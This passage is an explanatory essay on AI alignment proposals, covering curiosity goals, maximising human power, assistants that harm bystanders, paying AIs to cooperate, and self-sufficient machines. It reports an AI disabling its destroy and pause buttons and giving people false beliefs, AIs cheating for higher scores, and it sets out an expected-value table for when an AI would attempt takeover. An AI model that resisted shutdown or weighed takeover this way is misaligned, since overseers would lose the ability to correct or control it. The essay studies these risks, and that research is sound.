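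Alexander grants that every other goal has this problem, but he thinks a plan based on curiosity makes it harder to solve. Developers can test how well an AI follows orders by giving it office work, whereas few commercial tasks test whether it is curious in the right way. Someone who orders an AI to be curious can also order it to stop when it starts dissecting people, but an AI whose final goal is curiosity has no reason to obey.

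### The best case for the plan

Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole safety plan. There is a better case for Musk's argument than the comparison with asteroids.

An agent that wants to know about the actual world can't replace people with simulations built from general principles. Those would show what creatures like people might do, but not what these particular people will do. The agent would also need real people to check the simulations against. And because people keep inventing things, the agent may not run out of things to learn from them as quickly as it would from a colony of rats.

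Such an agent would also give up little by keeping people alive. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so a very mild interest in people could be enough reason to keep them, such as the slight preference for leaving them alone that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss.

This argument is reasonable, but it assumes a patient agent. With a discount factor of 0.5, the agent in the example would dismantle the colony as soon as it expected less than 2.5 bits a year, which would happen after one year if the yield halved. The agent would also start out on Earth, so the materials nearest to it would be Earth's. Even if everything went well, the argument only gives an AI a reason to keep enough people to study, under whatever conditions it finds most informative. It gives the AI no reason to let those people decide how many of them there are or how they live.

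### Minds that nobody can influence

People in such a reserve might want to change the keeper's mind. The keeper's plasticity, the influence of its observations on its actions, limits how far they can do so, because people are part of what it observes. If its plasticity is zero for some period, no vote, argument or plea affects what it does in that period, even if it bears nobody any ill will. Abel and colleagues proved that an agent with the maximum possible control over its observations is in this position.

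An agent that doesn't respond to people is dangerous when it also has wide control over things they need. Unresponsiveness alone isn't always a disaster. Comets don't respond to people either, and people live with them without trouble.

A responsive agent is not necessarily safe either. It might respond to what it sees through its telescope and ignore what people say. Worse, it might respond to people in order to cancel out what they do. Suppose an office worker opens or closes a window at random at each step, and a heater adjusts its output to keep the room at 20 degrees. The worker has one bit of influence over the heater per step but none over the temperature. An agent that watched everyone and corrected for whatever they did would be highly plastic, but it would leave people as powerless as if it ignored them. People's power therefore has to be judged by what they can achieve.

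### Making human power the goal

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes an AI whose only goal is to increase people's power to get what they might want, which is close to the idea Musk heard in Puerto Rico. The AI considers a wide range of goals that a person could have, each of which is a set of situations the person might want to bring about. It doesn't try to work out what anyone actually wants, because people's goals change and an AI can easily misread them.

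For each possible goal, the AI first predicts how the person would act. It assumes a mixture of habit and imperfect planning, and it assumes that the person allows for the worst the AI might do without breaking a promise. Then it calculates V, the probability that the person would achieve the goal, given what the AI will really do. The person's power in bits is

W = log₂ X, where X = Σ V²

and the sum runs over all the possible goals. (The exponent can be any number above 1. Heitzig and Potham use 2 in their experiment.) The table shows some cases with four possible outcomes, each of which counts as one goal.

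| What the person can do | V for each outcome | X | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose any outcome | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 | 2 bits |
| Choose between two coin tosses | ½, ½, ½, ½ | 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and the outcome is certain | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 bits |
| Nothing, and the outcome is random | ¼, ¼, ¼, ¼ | ¼ | −2 bits |

Squaring the probabilities gives the AI a reason to make people's prospects more reliable. Oddly, it also means that a person who can choose between two coin tosses has no more power than a person whose outcome is already fixed. A smaller exponent would avoid this. With 1.5, the first person has half a bit of power and the second still has none.

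When several people are involved, the AI's reward at each moment is

U = −(Σ 1/X)^1.1

where the sum now runs over people. Dividing by X makes the AI care most about those who have least. The exponent of 1.1 discourages it from giving people a lot of power at one time and very little at another. The AI adds up its discounted future rewards and usually takes the best action, but not always, in case the formula leaves out something important.

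Heitzig and Potham designed the formula to protect a person's last choice. If someone has two options, removing one raises their 1/X from ½ to 1. If one other person also has two options, even an unlimited number of new ones would lower that person's 1/X by no more than ½, so the AI won't make the trade. But this protection can fail when many people benefit. If a million people each went from 1,000 options to 1,001, the sum would fall by almost 1, so the AI would take away somebody's last choice to bring that about.

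Much of the behaviour that Heitzig and Potham derive from the goal is attractive. The AI makes promises and labels its buttons, because people can achieve more when they know what it will do. It asks for confirmation before it does something irreversible. It also avoids giving people more options than they can handle. If β measures how reliably a person picks the right option, the best number to offer is

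(e^β − 1)/(exponent − 1)

which is about 19 for β = 3 and an exponent of 2. With 19 options, the person's power is 2.4 bits. With 100, the person makes so many mistakes that it falls to 1.5. An AI that maximised empowerment in the older sense would offer as many options as it could.

In a small grid world, an AI with this goal learned to fetch a key, unlock a door that a person couldn't open and then move out of the way. It did so in all five training runs without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is encouraging, but the experiment included only one person, so it couldn't test how the AI would treat people whose interests conflict.

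Heitzig and Potham acknowledge the AI's less attractive behaviour. It may give people false beliefs about one another if these lead them to coordinate better. Its research may increase its own power more than anyone else's, since people won't understand all the results. If it has a pause button and a destroy button, it will usually disable the destroy button, because it couldn't help anyone once destroyed. It may also disable the pause button if it thinks it is helping a great deal.

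Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether these effects are bad, since the AI produces them only when they increase total human power. But the AI estimates that total using its own model of the world, and people would need the pause button most if that model were wrong. Heitzig and Potham warn that faults in training might give the AI a convenient but inaccurate model, and they call for independent attempts to break the approach.

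### Helping one person at another's expense

An AI that serves only one person has no reason to protect anyone else's options. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured how such an assistant affects a bystander. In each of their 5 × 5 grids, a user and a bystander walked towards goals that kept moving, while an assistant rearranged boxes that could block their way. Some assistants learned to increase the user's influence over the next three steps, and others learned to infer the user's goal and help with it. Yang and colleagues compared the bystander's influence with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

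The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander lost influence, out of 100 for each kind of assistant.

| What the assistant can do | Increases user's influence | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants weren't trying to harm anyone. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back and then stood on the goal. Another left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander for three steps did so repeatedly if they were helping with an inferred goal. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The assistants that increased the user's influence had less reason to freeze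 the bystander, since their calculations already modelled its movements as random.

More capable assistants were not always worse, then, and the choice of goal mattered most for the assistants that could do most. (The percentages count how often the bystander lost influence, not how much. Random behaviour is also a debatable baseline, because a random assistant will sometimes free a trapped bystander by luck.)

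The obvious remedy is for the assistant to maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's influence, which Yang and colleagues tried. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had reduced the bystander's influence, the new one increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached fewer goals, so buyers might well prefer the original. The remedy is also hard to extend to a crowd, because the assistant has to know what every bystander can do.

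### Giving an AI what it wants

Sometimes people could avoid a conflict by giving an AI what it wants. For example, an AI might want a high score on its task, which its developers can grant while giving up almost nothing. Redwood Research compares such wants to hunger. Most people would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, but a hungry person who has access to food isn't dangerous.

Punishing the AI instead may make matters worse. If developers penalise it whenever they catch it cheating for a higher score, it may end up cheating only when they can't catch it. Redwood Research therefore proposes giving the AI nearly everything it wants as long as nobody catches it undermining its developers' control, perhaps with a small bonus for good work.

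Suppose the best thing the developers could give the AI without much sacrifice is worth 1 to it, and being caught attempting a takeover is worth 0. The developers offer it something worth 0.99 if it cooperates. If the AI thinks they will keep their word with probability t, cooperating is worth 0.99t. If a takeover would succeed with probability p, and the AI could then give itself what it wants, attempting one is worth p. The AI cooperates as long as p is below 0.99t.

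| Situation | Cooperate | Take over | Better for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No payment, ordinary work is worth 0.3, p = 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Take over |
| Payment, full trust, p = 0.6 | 0.99 | 0.6 | Cooperate |
| Payment, half trust, p = 0.6 | 0.495 | 0.6 | Take over |
| Payment, full trust, p = 0.995 | 0.99 | 0.995 | Take over |
| Payment, full trust, p = 0.6, and winning also serves an ambition worth 1 | 0.99 | 1.2 | Take over |

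Developers can build trust, for instance by keeping their promises even in experiments, though an AI may still doubt them because they control so much of what it believes. They can do much less about an AI that is nearly certain to win, and Redwood Research accepts that the approach won't work indefinitely as AI becomes more powerful. An AI that overestimates its chances is dangerous for the same reason.

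The ambition in the last row is the insatiable preference that Yudkowsky and Soares warn about. Paying such an AI can even make it more dangerous. Suppose 90% of its unwanted motivation is cheap to satisfy and 10% is a desire for power. Once the developers satisfy the cheap part, the desire for power drives most of the remaining unwanted behavior, although the AI still has a payment to lose if they catch it.

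Finding out what an AI wants may be the hardest part. Redwood Research tried the idea in two chats with Claude 4.6 Opus, which generally denied having preferences, though in one chat it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. It is unclear how reliable that denial is. An AI that is paid regardless of how well it performs may also stop trying when a task becomes difficult, but an AI that no longer worries about its score might do more honest work on tasks that nobody can check.

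The approach suits homeostatic goals well, since an agent whose needs are all within range can't be tempted with more. It doesn't suit Musk's curious AI, which would always have a use for more data, however much its developers gave it as a reward.

### Machines that need nothing from people

An agent with a self-sufficient goal would need no payment and could stay satisfied with what it already had, so it would have no reason to take anyone's land or power supply. But it would also have no reason to help anyone or keep anyone alive.

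An AI that depends on people for electricity and repairs harms itself by harming them. Musk gives a similar reason for keeping people around, 虎嗅网 reports. He thinks people should remain as digital intelligence's last safeguard, because they are resilient and well adapted to the Earth, while nobody knows yet how robust digital intelligence is. That reason holds only until machines have shown they can look after themselves.

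An agent that is indifferent to people could still coexist with them, as neighbours who never trade can live side by side for generations. But if it has no use for them, it has no reason to check whether its waste heat is killing their crops, unless its designer gave it one. It also may not be able to keep pursuing its goal with only its own resources if it has to build up ever larger reserves against rare disasters.

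Remmelt Ellen, who works on AI safety, argues that self-sufficient machinery would eventually displace living things, however friendly it was at first. Ellen uses "self-sufficient" to mean that the machinery learns and makes its own replacement parts, not that its goal is modest. Its parts and code will vary, and variants that affect their surroundings in ways that help them last or multiply will become more common, whether or not any machine intends this. The process could be slow. A variant that starts as one millionth of the total and grows 1% faster per year than the rest would take about 1,400 years to reach half. But machines and living things need different conditions (dry air without oxygen would slow rust, for example), so Ellen expects the machinery to make the Earth unsurvivable for people.

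Mitchell Porter offers the cattle of India as a counterexample. People there could eat them, but the Hindu majority has never accepted that, so a more intelligent species can restrain itself for the sake of a less intelligent one. Porter thinks a civilisation of machines could have a similar culture, and that individual machines could have something like an instinct against pollution.

Ellen replies that Hinduism is only about 4,000 years old, a very short time in evolutionary terms. Cattle and people are both mammals that need much the same environment, and people also get milk from cattle. A person who eats meat stops growing at adult size, while machinery that consumed the living world could use it to keep growing. Ellen therefore thinks that restraint would have to be almost universal among the machines. These differences make the cattle a weak guide to what machines would do. Still,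 as Ellen points out, some people in India slaughter cattle, and the cattle have survived this imperfect restraint.

Ellen and Porter disagree more deeply about whether machines could control their own evolution. Ellen argues that they couldn't, because a system can control only what it can measure, model and correct, while selection works through every physical effect the system has. Porter sees no proof that such control is impossible and thinks it depends on the minds and the world in question.

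Ashby's law gives Ellen some support, but machines could protect their designs by destroying any copy that differs from the original, whatever the difference, much as a shell protects a tortoise from many kinds of attack. Suppose they make a billion copies a year, one copy in a million has a harmful change, and each check misses one change in a thousand. One harmful copy would then get through every year with a single check, but only one every billion years with four independent checks.

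Porter likewise suggests safeguards so redundant that harm would occur only if they all failed at once. Ellen answers that redundancy works for aircraft because the conditions are stable, whereas learning machinery keeps changing its code and hardware in ways its original safeguards weren't designed for. This is Ellen's best point, and it counts most against machines with open-ended goals. A machine that only has to keep a building at 20 degrees could reject every change to its design. An agent whose goal is to learn without limit can't do the same, because it will have reason to improve the design it learns with, and it would have to build new safeguards as fast as it changed. However, a machine that never changes may lose out to rivals that do, so people could rely on it for long only if something also kept those rivals in check.
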